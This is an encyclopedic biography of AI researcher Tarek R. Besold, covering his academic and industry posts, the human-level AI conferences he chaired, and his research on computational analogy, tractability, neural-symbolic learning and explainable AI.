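# Tarek R. Besold: from cognitive science to industrial AI research

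## Education, posts and service to the research community

Tarek R. Besold is a German artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who heads the Barcelona office of Sony AI, the Sony group's AI research arm. He studied mathematics, earned a doctorate in cognitive science at Osnabrück, and worked at universities in Italy, Germany and Britain before moving into industry. He first tried to model the human mind, and later tested other people's AI systems and applied AI in health care and scientific research.

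Cognitive science studies how people perceive, reason and learn, and treats thinking as a kind of information processing. According to the handbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence and High-Level Cognition*, AI shares that interest but aims to build machines that solve problems. Research on human-level AI aims to build machines whose general abilities match a human's. Symbolic AI works with explicit statements and rules, such as logical formulae, while neural AI learns from examples by adjusting the numerical connections in a network. Much of Besold's research concerns ways to combine the two. In *Call for Papers for AGI'18, BICA'18, and NeSy'18*, Besold (2018) gave the usual reason for wanting both: neural networks had become the best tools for perceptual tasks such as recognising images and speech, but symbolic systems still typically handled reasoning, planning and explanation.

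In an interview for Sony AI's *Sights on AI* (2024), Besold traced his career to a "desire to understand the human mind by attempting to recreate it". He took up computer science alongside mathematics and soon became interested in the overlap between computer science and psychology. Later he became interested in computational creativity, the study of programs that produce creative work or help people produce it. He said AI was a fringe subject when he entered the field and had not yet recovered from the disappointment over rule-based expert systems in the early 1990s.

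### Education and posts

The sources date Besold's university years well but give few dates for his years at companies. *Tarek Besold*, an alumni page of the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation in Amsterdam, gives exact dates for his time in Osnabrück and Bozen-Bolzano and an exact start date for Bremen. The years of his mathematics degree and doctorate come from a CV in *Dr. Tarek R. Besold*, a speaker page from the European Forum Alpbach, an Austrian conference. *Tarek R. Besold, PhD*, on his own website, gives the months he spent in Edinburgh.

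The biographies list Besold's jobs from London onwards in order but give no dates. NeSy (2018), a workshop on neural-symbolic AI, sent out a call for papers on 22 May 2018 that gives his address at City, University of London, for questions, so he had started there by then. His Sony AI staff page, *Tarek Besold*, links him to a company post of 13 December 2023 about its research at that year's NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. His three jobs between City and Sony must therefore fit into about five and a half years, though it remains unknown when each began and ended.

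| Period | Institution | Course or post | Source for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2009 | University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, with a period in Zaragoza | MSc in mathematics | European Forum Alpbach |
| 2010–2011 | University of Amsterdam | Logic Year | ILLC |
| 1 March 2011 – 30 September 2015 | University of Osnabrück | Doctoral student, then postdoctoral fellow | ILLC |
| January – June 2014 | University of Edinburgh | Academic visitor | Besold |
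| 1 October 2015 – 31 August 2016 | Free University of Bozen-Bolzano | Postdoctoral fellow | ILLC |
| From 1 September 2016; end unknown | University of Bremen | Postdoctoral researcher | ILLC |
| In post by 22 May 2018; start and end unknown | City, University of London | Lecturer in data science | NeSy |
| Between May 2018 and December 2023 | Alpha Health, Barcelona | AI lead and senior research scientist; chief science officer | Order of posts only |
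| Between May 2018 and December 2023 | neurocat, Berlin | Chief technology officer | Order of posts only |
| Between May 2018 and December 2023 | DEKRA | Head of strategic AI | Order of posts only |
| In post by December 2023; still listed in spring 2026 | Sony AI, Barcelona | Senior research scientist, later senior staff research scientist | Sony AI |

Sony AI also states that Besold did part of his studies in Zaragoza, but does not give the years. He then went to Amsterdam for the Logic Year, and by March 2011 he was in Osnabrück.

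At Osnabrück, Besold joined the AI Research Group of the Institute of Cognitive Science. The group had a program called Heuristic-Driven Theory Projection, which computes analogies by looking for shared structure in two subjects written as logical formulae. His doctorate dealt in part with the computational limits of that program, according to *On Cognitive Aspects of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Besold, 2016), a four-page journal summary of the thesis. According to his CV, he did the PhD from 2011 to 2014, which leaves about a year as a postdoctoral fellow before he moved on. He also took part in COINVENT, an EU-funded project on the theory of concept invention, and remains an associate member of the group.

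In the last year of his doctorate, he visited the Centre for Intelligent Systems and their Applications, part of the University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics. He spent eleven months as a postdoctoral fellow at the KRDB Research Centre, where the computer science faculty of the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano in South Tyrol, Italy, does its work on knowledge and data. He then worked at the University of Bremen in the Digital Media Lab, part of the university's Center for Computing and Communication Technologies.

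Besold's only recorded assistant professorship was at City, his last university employer. According to OEB's *Tarek R. Besold*, a speaker page from an education conference, his research there was at the intersection of AI, computational creativity and cognitive systems. In practice, he worked on neural-symbolic AI and explanation.

His first company, Alpha Health, was the digital-health venture of the telecoms group Telefónica and now operates as Koa Health. Two biographies from his time there, Rise of AI's *Dr. Tarek R. Besold* and Falling Walls' *Tarek Besold*, list him as AI lead and senior research scientist. He had become chief science officer by the time he left, according to 1E9's *Tarek R. Besold, CTO, neurocat GmbH*, which dates from his next job at neurocat, a Berlin start-up that tests the quality and safety of AI systems. He then moved to DEKRA, a multinational testing and certification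 company. Alongside these jobs, he chaired the German national committee on AI standards from 2018 to 2023, according to *Tarek R. Besold*, a speaker page from the mobile industry trade fair MWC Barcelona.

His rank at Sony AI has risen. In June 2024, Sony AI introduced him as a senior research scientist in charge of its Scientific Discovery project, shortly after announcing Barcelona as a new base for the team. MWC Barcelona lists him as a senior staff research scientist who leads the same project and heads the Barcelona office. A Sony AI job advertisement under his name, for a research scientist in data mining, preferably based in Barcelona, closed on 26 September 2025. The staff page still listed him in spring 2026, the latest dated evidence for his present post.

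### The human-level AI conferences

Besold's largest service to the field was as general chair of the Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence (HLAI), which brought several existing meetings together in the same place in the same week. He chaired it both times it met, in New York in 2016 and in Prague in 2018.

In 2016 there were four of them, and HLAI 2016 gave their full names and edition numbers:

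- the Ninth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI), for work on machines with general intelligence at the human level and possibly beyond it;
- that year's conference on Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA), for designs that borrow from natural intelligence;
- the Eleventh International Workshop on Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (NeSy);
- the Fourth International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Cognition (AIC).

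The New School hosted them from 16 to 19 July. HLAI 2016 gives two reasons for the timing. It was sixty years since the 1956 Dartmouth meeting effectively founded AI as a discipline, and many of the founders had hoped to recreate high-level intelligence computationally. The International Joint Conference on AI, one of the field's main general conferences, was held in New York immediately beforehand. The organisers wanted to give scattered groups that shared the founders' goal a place to meet, and to close what they called the "social and conceptual gaps" between them.

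The meetings were only loosely joined. According to HLAI 2016, participants registered through their own meeting and followed its programme, but shared events such as the opening reception and the keynote lectures. The choice of keynote speakers shows some effort to reach across the camps. HLAI 2016 announced Stephen Grossberg of Boston University, on brain resonances and conscious experience, along with Gary Marcus of New York University, John Laird of the University of Michigan and David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory. The event also included a doctoral consortium and a demonstration session. Since each meeting kept its own chair and papers, the general chair's job was presumably more to coordinate than to choose the science.

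Besold announced that the second edition, from 22 to 25 August 2018, would include the eleventh AGI conference, the ninth BICA conference and the thirteenth NeSy workshop. AIC had dropped out. The local host was GoodAI, a general AI research company in Prague. Its chief operating officer, Olga Afanasjeva, told Charles University that it helps to have everyone meet in one place, and that Prague made sense because GoodAI was there.

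For the more public side of this edition, GoodAI organised a track on the future of AI and two panels, one on investment and innovation policy and the other on a possible race to build AI and its effects on society. GoodAI's *HLAI Conference* reports the host's own figures of more than 500 attendees and over 40 expert speakers, with people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Facebook's AI laboratory, the United Nations and DARPA, the US defence research agency.

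Besold's role in the conference is better supported than most of his service record, because other people vouch for it. GoodAI credits him with creating the conference and puts him at the head of the organising team as general chair, above the chairs of the three meetings: Ben Goertzel for AGI, Alexei Samsonovich for BICA and Artur d'Avila Garcez for NeSy. GoodAI's *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018* thanks him as conference chair for making people feel at home. The computer science bibliography dblp independently confirms the make-up of the two editions in its entry *Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence (HLAI)*, which lists none after 2018.

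### Workshops, books and journals

At HLAI 2018, Besold also co-chaired the programme of the NeSy workshop with d'Avila Garcez. The workshop series had begun in Edinburgh in 2005. They took papers on subjects ranging from logical reasoning inside neural networks to the extraction of readable knowledge from trained ones. Reviewers commented in writing and again in person at the workshop, and accepted papers then went to an online journal of applied logic. GoodAI lists only d'Avila Garcez as NeSy chair, but the call for papers has both names.

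He has co-edited two books, according to his CV from European Forum Alpbach. Atlantis Press published *Computational Creativity Research: Towards Creative Machines*, edited by Besold, Marco Schorlemmer and Alan Smaill, in 2015. *Concept Invention* was then forthcoming from Springer, with Besold listed fourth of seven editors and Roberto Confalonieri first. Its subject is close to that of the COINVENT project.

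The same CV lists some honours from these years: second place in the 2013 Falling Walls Young Innovator of the Year award, a best-paper award at the 2015 International Conference on Computational Creativity, and a keynote at JELIA, the European conference on logic in AI, in 2016. It also lists memberships of the German societies for informatics and for cognitive science, and of international associations for neural-symbolic learning and for ontology (in computing, the formal description of concepts).

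OEB and Rise of AI both credit Besold with "different editorial functions" at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, *Frontiers in Psychology: Cognition* and *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures*, but neither specifies the functions or the years. Both also describe him as "founder and/or organizer" of several workshop series spanning AI and cognitive science, without naming any. These claims come from his own publicity and still need confirmation from the journals or workshop programmes.

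### How reliable the biographies are

Most of the career record rests on biographies that Besold or his employers supplied. There are many of them, but some repeat the same text, so they confirm each other less than their number suggests. The OEB and Rise of AI biographies share whole sentences, and MWC Barcelona's is almost word for word the same as Sony CSL's *Tarek Besold*, a notice for a talk at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris. Even the exact dates from Amsterdam may come from Besold, since ILLC lets alumni request changes to their entries.

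The sources differ mostly on his job titles. 1E9 described him as neurocat's CTO while he worked there, and his Sony AI staff page still gives that title, but the two later speaker biographies give "interim CTO". MWC Barcelona also lists a vice-presidency at the parent company, DEKRA SE. His own website omits it, though he could well have held both DEKRA titles. For his City post in London, OEB gives "Research Fellow" in the heading and "Lecturer" in the text below. Lecturer is more likely, since every other account of the post gives that title. The Alpbach CV lists his Bremen job as a research associateship, while the Amsterdam entry lists it as "Postdoctoral Associate/Lecturer".

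Besold's own website is out of date. It still lists him as a senior research scientist at Sony AI and as chairman of the standards committee, a post he held until 2023 according to later biographies. It also misstates the committee's number as NA 042-01-42 GA. The number is NA 043-01-42 GA on *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 1 Strategic Advisory Group (SAG)*, a page published by DIN, the German standards institute. These discrepancies don't affect the order of his jobs or the institutions he worked for.

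## Doctoral work on analogy and the limits of computation

Besold's doctoral research centred on analogy-making, finding a structure that two domains share and using it to transfer knowledge from one to the other. He had already surveyed the subject in a "minithesis" for his Logic Year certificate in Amsterdam. His supervisor there was Michiel van Lambalgen, who held the university's chair of logic and cognitive science.

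Besold's survey *Computational Models of Analogy-Making* divides existing programs into three classes. Symbolic programs follow steps that a reader can trace, but they cope badly with situations their designers did not foresee. Connectionist (neural) programs adapt and learn better, but their answers are hard to explain. Hybrid programs combine the two approaches and keep some of the faults of each. Besold thought only hybrids might eventually reason in a nearly human way, "if so at all".

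The oldest program he examined closely was Thomas Evans's ANALOGY, from the 1960s. It solved puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to which?", using geometric figures from a 1942 test for college freshmen. Evans estimated that it could compete with high-school students, though Besold found no later test of that estimate. The program had trouble when a relation had to change along with the objects. If "above" in the first pair of figures corresponded to "below" in the second, it dropped the relation and could miss the answer.

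The last system in the survey was the Osnabrück group's Heuristic-Driven Theory Projection (HDTP), which was then mostly a design, partly implemented in the programming language Prolog. HDTP is purely symbolic. Besold had given such systems poorer long-term prospects than hybrids, but he went on to spend much of his doctorate on it. Helmar Gust, Kai-Uwe Kühnberger and Ute Schmid had described HDTP in 2006, and Ulf Krumnack and colleagues introduced its later matching method in 2007. Besold worked and published with Gust, Kühnberger and Krumnack at Osnabrück.

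In the abstract of *On Cognitive Aspects of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Besold lists four parts of his doctoral thesis. He examined how hard HDTP's analogies are to compute, exactly or approximately. He used HDTP to model tasks from cognitive psychology and the learning sciences. He argued that formal methods can guide the design of AI systems. He also discussed whether human-level AI counts as a science and how to measure its progress. He worked on the mathematics with Robert Robere, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto.

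### How HDTP computes an analogy

HDTP starts from two domains, a better-known source and a target. Each is a finite set of formulae in first-order logic, a notation for facts and rules about objects. The standard example compares the solar system with an early model of the atom. The source might contain attracts(sun, planet), and the target attracts(nucleus, electron).

The program then uses anti-unification to look for a formula that covers both. Anti-unification keeps what two formulae share and puts variables where they differ. Here the result is attracts(X, Y). Replacing X with "sun" and Y with "planet" gives back the source formula, while "nucleus" and "electron" give back the target.

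In ordinary first-order logic, as Gordon Plotkin showed in 1970, two terms always have exactly one most specific generalisation, apart from the choice of variable names. But this basic method misses structure that the two domains share in different surroundings. HDTP therefore also allows variables that take arguments, such as F in F(X, Y), where F can stand for a relation. To stop the generalisations from becoming arbitrarily complex, it permits only four kinds of substitution. Besold and Robere (2013), in *When Almost Is Not Even Close*, give their costs:

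- A renaming swaps one variable for another that takes the same number of arguments, and costs 0.
- A fixation replaces a variable with a specific symbol, such as "sun" or "attracts", and costs 1.
- A permutation changes the order of the arguments and costs 1.
- An argument insertion wraps k neighbouring arguments in a new variable, or adds a new variable without arguments if k is 0. It costs k + 1.

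The attraction example needs two fixations on each side, so the source and the target each have a cost of 2. If the target formula were attracted_by(electron, nucleus) instead, the generalisation would be F(X, Y). Recovering the source would then take three fixations, for F, X and Y. Recovering the target would take the same three plus a permutation, for a cost of 4. Without the permutation, the target's cost would be only 3, but the sun would correspond to the electron.

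With these extra substitutions, two formulae can have several most specific generalisations. HDTP ranks them by complexity and selects the least complex. Besold suggested in his minithesis that allowing several answers might even suit a model of human thought, since people can also draw more than one analogy between the same two subjects.

Real domains contain many formulae, and HDTP matches them in pairs. It favours matches that reuse earlier substitutions, so once X links the sun to the nucleus, another formula about the sun is a good candidate for a match with one about the nucleus. It also has to balance covering as much of both domains as possible against keeping the substitutions simple, because wider coverage usually requires more complex ones.

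The final step is transfer. If the source also contains revolves_around(planet, sun) and the target has nothing similar, HDTP can use the established links to produce revolves_around(electron, nucleus). This is a hypothesis that still needs testing, and physicists later gave up the idea that electrons follow planetary orbits.

HDTP is more flexible than its best-known symbolic rival, the Structure-Mapping Engine, which aligns relations only if they have the same name. HDTP can match "attracts" with "attracted_by", but this gives it many more possible matches to search through.

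### The Tractable AGI thesis

Besold and Robere took their approach to this search problem from cognitive science. Psychologists often describe a mental capacity as a function from inputs to outputs, but the experimental data may fit several such functions. Some researchers proposed narrowing the choice to functions that a brain with limited resources could compute. An early version of this proposal, the P-Cognition thesis, required human capacities to be computable in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square. In 2008 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij proposed a looser requirement, the FPT-Cognition thesis.

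A problem is in the class FPT (fixed-parameter tractable) if some method solves it in at most about f(k) × n^c steps, where n is the size of the input, k measures a chosen feature of it, and c is a constant. f may grow very fast, so the method is practical only when k is small.

Suppose a building has n junctions joined by corridors, with at most one corridor between any two junctions, and we want to know whether k guards standing at junctions can watch every corridor. Checking every set of junctions takes 2^n steps, which is about 10^15 for n = 50. A better method picks an unwatched corridor and tries a guard at each end in turn, since one of the two ends must have one. It repeats this for the next unwatched corridor. With k guards to place, it explores at most 2^k possibilities, each taking roughly n steps. For n = 50 and k = 5, that makes 1,600 steps. For k = 40, it would be about 5 ×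 10^13, and most of the advantage would be lost.

In *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*, Besold and Robere (2013) applied van Rooij's idea to machines. Their Tractable AGI thesis (AGI here means "artificial and general intelligence") requires every model of a cognitive capacity in AI to be fixed-parameter tractable for at least one parameter that stays small in practice. They reasoned that computers, like brains, are finite systems with limited resources.

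This turns a hypothesis about people into a design rule for engineers. Engineers can buy faster computers, but faster hardware helps little against exponential growth. If a calculation takes 2^n steps, a machine a thousand times faster can only handle an n of about 60 in the time the slower machine needs for an n of 50.

Besold and Robere also drew on a theorem that a problem is fixed-parameter tractable exactly when a fast procedure can shrink every instance to an equivalent one whose size depends only on k. In the guard puzzle with k = 5, any junction with more than five corridors needs a guard, because otherwise each of those corridors would need its own guard at the far end. Once these guards are placed, no remaining junction has more than five corridors, so five guards can watch at most 25 corridors. If more than 25 are left, the answer is no. Otherwise, the remaining puzzle has at most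 25 corridors, however large the building was.

Besold and Robere saw a similarity to how people solve problems, since experiments had found that people often reduce a hard problem to a simpler one with the same solution. Psychologists who study heuristics, or mental shortcuts, had no agreed formal account of that reduction, so the two offered the theorem as a starting point. They did not test the idea on people.

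They meant the thesis to help researchers decide which models deserve more work. Their example was the move from logic to probability in models of human reasoning. Logics that allow a reasoner to withdraw conclusions had lost favour partly because they turned out to be computationally very hard. But finding the most probable explanation of a set of observations is also hard, even approximately. A modeller who switched to probability would therefore still have to find a parameter that makes the calculation manageable.

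### How hard the analogies are to compute

Robere and Besold (2012) had already applied this kind of analysis to HDTP in *Complex Analogies*. They left out the step in which the system derives new formulae from a domain before matching. That step has no general solution, because no program can decide in every case whether a formula follows from others in first-order logic. For matching, they asked whether two terms have a common generalisation with at least a given number of variables when only certain substitutions are allowed.

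| Permitted substitutions | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Renamings and fixations | Polynomial time |
| The same, plus at most p permutations | NP-complete; W[1]-hard for m and p; FPT for s, r and p |
| The same, plus at most a argument insertions | NP-complete; W[1]-hard for m, p and a |

In the table, m is the required number of variables that take arguments, s is the largest number of subterms in an input term, and r is the largest number of arguments any symbol takes.

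For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. A polynomial-time method for one such problem would make all of them solvable in polynomial time and prove that P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Similarly, if a problem is W[1]-hard for the parameters m and p, then keeping both small almost certainly does not give a method whose running time has the form f(k) × n^c. This is true for HDTP even with a single permutation. The original version of the system used a different matching method, and its central problem is W[2]-hard, which is at least as discouraging.

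The positive FPT result is weaker than it looks. The number of subterms grows with the length of the term, so keeping s and r small nearly requires short terms. The result could still be useful in a domain made up of many short formulae.

In *When Almost Is Not Even Close*, Besold and Robere asked whether approximate answers would be easier to find. They used a link to the clique problem, the task of finding the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a group within a fixed factor of the largest, such as half its size. They concluded that HDTP's matching with permutations has no such constant-factor approximation either.

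The theorem concerns finding the most complex generalisation, which Besold and Robere justify as the one that might preserve the most information, whereas HDTP selects the least complex. The result therefore rules out one reasonable way of approximating a good analogy, but does not directly show that HDTP's own selection rule is hard to approximate.

The authors used the table to advise designers to start with matching without permutations, because it is fast. They also connected their results to an experiment in which anxious people switched from matching complex relations to matching simple attributes. They argued that relational matches usually need permutations, so people with less working memory to spare can be expected to avoid such matches. The experiment fits this account, but it did not measure permutations, and anxious people may choose simpler comparisons for other reasons.

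Researchers had applied the same approach to HDTP's main rival. *What Does (and Doesn’t) Make Analogical Problem Solving Easy?* (2011) analysed Structure-Mapping Theory, the psychological theory behind the Structure-Mapping Engine. It found existing explanations incomplete and identified complete ones for experimenters to test.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

All these hardness results concern the worst case, so a program may be extremely slow on a few awkward inputs and still be fast on everything its users give it. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) cites this difference between worst and average cases as one reason arguments for hard limits on AI usually don't prove them.

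Besold and Robere had answered a related objection, that real computers are finite, so theorems about unlimited growth do not apply to them. They argued that a hardness result should be read as an upper limit on the size of instance a finite system can solve comfortably, with the exact limit depending on the problem. This answers the objection well, but it does not show that large, ordinary inputs are hard, since the hard ones could be rare.

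They can give a better answer by using parameters. If everyday analogies are easy, some feature presumably makes them so, and analysing the parameters can help find it. But a program can work well for years before anyone identifies that feature. The thesis is therefore more useful for working out why a model is slow than as a condition every model must meet in advance.

Van Rooij later used complexity theory to support a much larger claim, that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. She, Guest and colleagues presented a proof of this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* in 2024. Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto published a rebuttal online the same year, and it appeared in the journal *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2026. Guerzhoy argues that the proof establishes only that *some* functions are intractable to learn from data, even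 though a computer can generate examples of them quickly, and not that human language is one of them.

Guerzhoy also points out that evolution, a physical process, produced creatures with language. If producing them is intractable, then either P equals NP or something extraordinarily unlikely happened on Earth. This argument is less direct than the first, because evolution did not learn from a fixed set of examples. The first argument is enough to defeat the proof as it stands, and repairing the proof would require an exact definition of "human-like". Besold and Robere avoided that difficulty with HDTP because they could define its matching problem exactly. Their theorems hold for that problem, but other ways of making analogies may be easier.

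### Rationality, generality and concept invention

Besold also used HDTP to discuss why people give apparently irrational answers to simple puzzles. Theories based on logic, probability, heuristics and game theory define rationality in very different ways, and each has trouble with some of the experimental evidence. In *Rationality in Context*, Besold (2013) proposed that analogy and context could explain much of this evidence.

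One of the puzzles is the Wason selection task. People see four cards showing D, K, 3 and 7, and must test the rule that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. They need to turn over D and 7, but most get it wrong. They do much better when the cards describe drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 20, although the logic is the same. Besold's explanation is that people know what to do in a bar and can carry that knowledge over, whereas the letters and numbers remind them of nothing useful.

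He treated two other experiments in the same way. In one, people read that Marian will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has one. From this, 96% concluded that she would study late, but only 38% did so after also reading that she would study late if the library stayed open. Besold suggested that the extra sentence reminds people of times when a library was closed. In the other experiment, people read a description of Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Of these people, 85% judged it more probable that she was a bank teller *and* a feminist than that she was a bank teller, although the laws of probability rule this out. In Besold's view, the combined description fits Linda's profile better, and people find an analogy more easily when a situation is coherent.

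Besold outlined a system that would reason by analogy in four steps. It would retrieve a similar situation from memory, match it to the present problem with HDTP, transfer the relevant knowledge and apply it. He distinguished his approach from "ecological rationality", which explains reasoning mainly as an adaptation to the environment. He put more weight on the reasoner, who he thought would prefer analogy in any environment. He answered the objection that his theory sets no standard for good reasoning by saying that it was meant to describe and predict behaviour, and that one could still judge some analogies more reasonable than others.

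The proposal remained a sketch, with no new experiment or results from a working program. Its explanations are plausible, but he fitted them to answers that were already known. Predicting an answer would require knowing which situations a person remembers and which of them the puzzle will bring to mind. One of his suggestions for retrieval was to have HDTP build an analogy with every situation in memory and use the closest. His results with Robere from the same year suggest this could be very slow.

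Besold and Ute Schmid, one of HDTP's original developers, later argued in *Why Generality Is Key to Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that human-level AI requires generality. HDTP already had one kind of generality because it could accept any subject written in its logic, while its rival Copycat worked only on strings of letters. The drawback is that a system open to any subject must also accept the inputs that make matching hard.

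The same problem affected his work on conceptual blending, the subject of the COINVENT project. A blend combines parts of two ideas into a new one, as "houseboat" combines a house and a boat. HDTP could help with the first step, because its generalisation identifies what the two ideas have in common. Other researchers had used it to model how different ways of thinking about numbers can combine into new ones, and Besold and his Osnabrück colleagues had suggested it as the basis for a general theory of creativity. In *When Almost Is Not Even Close*, Besold and Robere doubted that HDTP could handle more than small, restricted examples unless researchers found a way of matching that needed less computation or a simpler way to represent the domains.

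## Research on neural-symbolic AI and explanation

Much of Besold's research in Bremen and London concerned the trade-off he had described in his minithesis between symbolic programs, which people can follow, and neural networks, which learn better. Nobody can simply read a rule off the numbers in a trained network. People can read and check a logical rule, but someone has to write it or a program must find it in data that may be noisy or incomplete. With Artur d'Avila Garcez and others, Besold studied ways to move knowledge between networks and rules. He also asked what an explanation has to provide and helped test whether people could use machine-produced explanations.

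### Moving knowledge between networks and rules

*Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez et al., 2017) surveys the field's theory, working systems and open problems. Its fourteen authors include Kai-Uwe Kühnberger from Osnabrück and Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington. They present it as a collection of their own views and report no new experiments.

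The systems they describe work in a cycle of four steps:

1. Engineers translate what they already know into the network, by setting its connections to match logical rules.
2. The network learns from examples, which changes the connections.
3. The network reasons, which here means computing outputs for new inputs.
4. An extraction method turns the trained network back into rules, which people can check, correct and reuse.

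Their detailed example is the Neural Symbolic Cognitive Agent (NSCA), which Leo de Penning, d'Avila Garcez and others had built to assess trainee drivers in a simulator. Its network has a visible layer, which holds observations such as the car's speed, and a hidden layer, in which each unit stands for a rule. The hidden units also receive their own values from the previous moment, so a rule can depend on what happened earlier. At each moment the network selects the rules that fit best, uses them to predict the observations, and adjusts its connections to reduce the error.

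One of the rules rates a driver well for stopping at an intersection when traffic is coming from the right. This rule depends on another, which defines when a car is "approaching" an intersection, and people disagree about how close that is. The engineers can write the definition in logic, leave the distance open, and let the network learn it from many drives.

In the test, five students each drove five scenarios while three instructors scored their skills. NSCA received 43 measurements from the simulator along with the scores. It learned to give scores similar to the instructors', and its knowledge could be written out as rules about events over time. Besold and colleagues do not say how close the scores were. Five students are too few to show that the system would work for drivers in general, and the researchers called for tests with more students and instructors.

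The survey also names several obstacles. Theorists had shown that symbolic and neural systems have roughly the same computing power, but almost all these results prove only that a translation exists, without providing a way to find the rules that match a given network. Real sensors also produce noisy numbers instead of symbols, and errors build up as a system reasons from them. Human experts cannot fully describe what they know, which makes the first step of the cycle harder.

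Another obstacle is the binding problem, the need for a network to keep track of which object fills which role. "The sun attracts the planet" and "the planet attracts the sun" contain the same parts, so a network that only registers which parts are present cannot distinguish them. The logic that HDTP used for analogies depends on this distinction throughout.

### What counts as an explanation

Extracting rules helps only if the rules explain something, and AI researchers did not agree on what counted as explaining. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, searched ten years of conference papers for words such as "explain" and "interpret". Cognitive scientists used them far more often than researchers in computer vision, language processing or neural networks. Language researchers tended to link explanation with features and examples, while neural-network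 researchers tended to link it with methods and algorithms. The search was crude because it matched parts of words and could not distinguish explanations of AI systems from other kinds.

The authors then proposed four kinds of system:

- An **opaque** system hides how it gets from input to output. One example is software that a company licenses without revealing how it works.
- An **interpretable** system lets users study the mathematics. In a regression model, for instance, they can compare the weights given to different features.
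- A **comprehensible** system supplies words or images that help users relate the output to the input. An image classifier might answer "factory" and also list the objects it found in the photograph.
- A **truly explainable** system would produce the line of reasoning itself. The authors suggested building one by adding a knowledge base and a reasoning program to a comprehensible system.

A system can be comprehensible even if its inner workings are opaque. Doctors often explain things to patients this way, naming the main findings but not how the tests work. With colleagues, they can go through the technical steps from symptoms to diagnosis, as an interpretable system would allow. Doran and colleagues wanted research on both kinds of system to continue, but thought it dangerous to leave the explaining to users, because two people with different background knowledge could explain the same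 decision differently.

Their solution has a serious weakness, because adding a reasoning program does not show that the objects it lists caused the network's decision. Suppose a network recognises factory photographs by a watermark that many of its training images shared. The reasoning program could still deduce "factory" from the machines in the picture. The deduction would be valid but would misdescribe how the network reached its decision. They did suggest drawing on research into extracting rules from the network itself, and such rules might do better.

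A system's category also depends on who is judging it. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treat understanding as a spectrum that depends partly on a person's background knowledge. A regression model may be interpretable to a statistician but opaque to a loan applicant. Doran and colleagues partly allowed for this by making comprehensibility a matter of degree. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) included the audience in its definition of explainable AI.

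In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), Besold and Sara Uckelman, a philosopher at Durham University, treated the listener as central to explanation. They rejected the view that explanation is simply a relation between facts that holds whether or not anyone knows about it. They thought this view was of little use to someone whose bank had refused them a loan. "The algorithm said no" may be the reason for the refusal, but it explains as little to the applicant as "because I said so" explains to a child.

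Besold and Uckelman used the example question "Why is that car red?" One could answer that it reflects light of certain wavelengths, that someone painted it red, or that red is the owner's favourite colour. All three may be true, but a physics class and a car dealer need different answers. In their view, a reason becomes an explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, helps the listener act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. They did not require strict truth, because physicists had learned a great deal from models of the atom that they later replaced.

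From this account and earlier research, they drew four requirements for explanations from AI systems:

- Users must understand the explanation and be able to adapt what they do as a result.
- It must be accurate enough for the situation, though some loss of accuracy may be worth the gain in clarity.
- It must be truthful enough, though it may simplify or leave out distressing details, as a doctor might.
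- It must satisfy users that they have found the answer they were looking for.

They considered each requirement necessary and the four together sufficient. But they set aside the question of how much truth is enough, and their account is weakest there. Suppose a system refuses a woman a loan because of her address, but the bank tells her the reason was her income. She understands the explanation, accepts it and tries to earn more. At first, only the demands for truth and accuracy count against the explanation, and neither has a threshold. She would not discover that it hadn't helped her until the bank refused her again.

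The paper has the same difficulty with myths. It calls Zeus's thunderbolt a poor explanation of thunder, although by its own third condition the thunderbolt should not be an explanation at all. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* is more sceptical. It argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, so it would be better to judge the systems by their outcomes. Judging outcomes could reveal an unfair pattern in a bank's refusals, but it would not tell an applicant what to change.

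### Testing people on machine-learned rules

Besold also worked with Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid, Christina Zeller and Alireza Tamaddoni-Nezhad on a way to measure understanding. Muggleton works in inductive logic programming, in which programs learn logical rules from examples.

Besold and his colleagues took their standard from the AI researcher Donald Michie, who distinguished three levels of machine learning in 1988. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches this to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the data alone. Nobody had shown that a system met the last standard, partly because there was no agreed measure of understanding. The team borrowed from school reading tests and defined a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which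 people can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly.

Their first experiment, in April 2016, used family relationships. A grandparent may be a father's father, a father's mother and so on, so a program that has only the concepts "father" and "mother" needs four rules to define "grandparent" and eight to define "great-grandparent". If it first invents the concept "parent", which takes two rules, it needs only one more for either relationship. The team wanted to know whether such inventions also help human readers.

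The team analysed answers from 78 cognitive science students at Osnabrück who had taken a Prolog course. Each student answered seven questions about each of four programs. Some saw familiar names such as "father", while others saw meaningless labels such as "q1". Familiar names helped, and students who could say what a program meant scored higher. The invented concept helped only with great-grandparents, and only when the labels were meaningless and students had not yet had to name the relationship. The evidence for this effect was weak (p = 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05).

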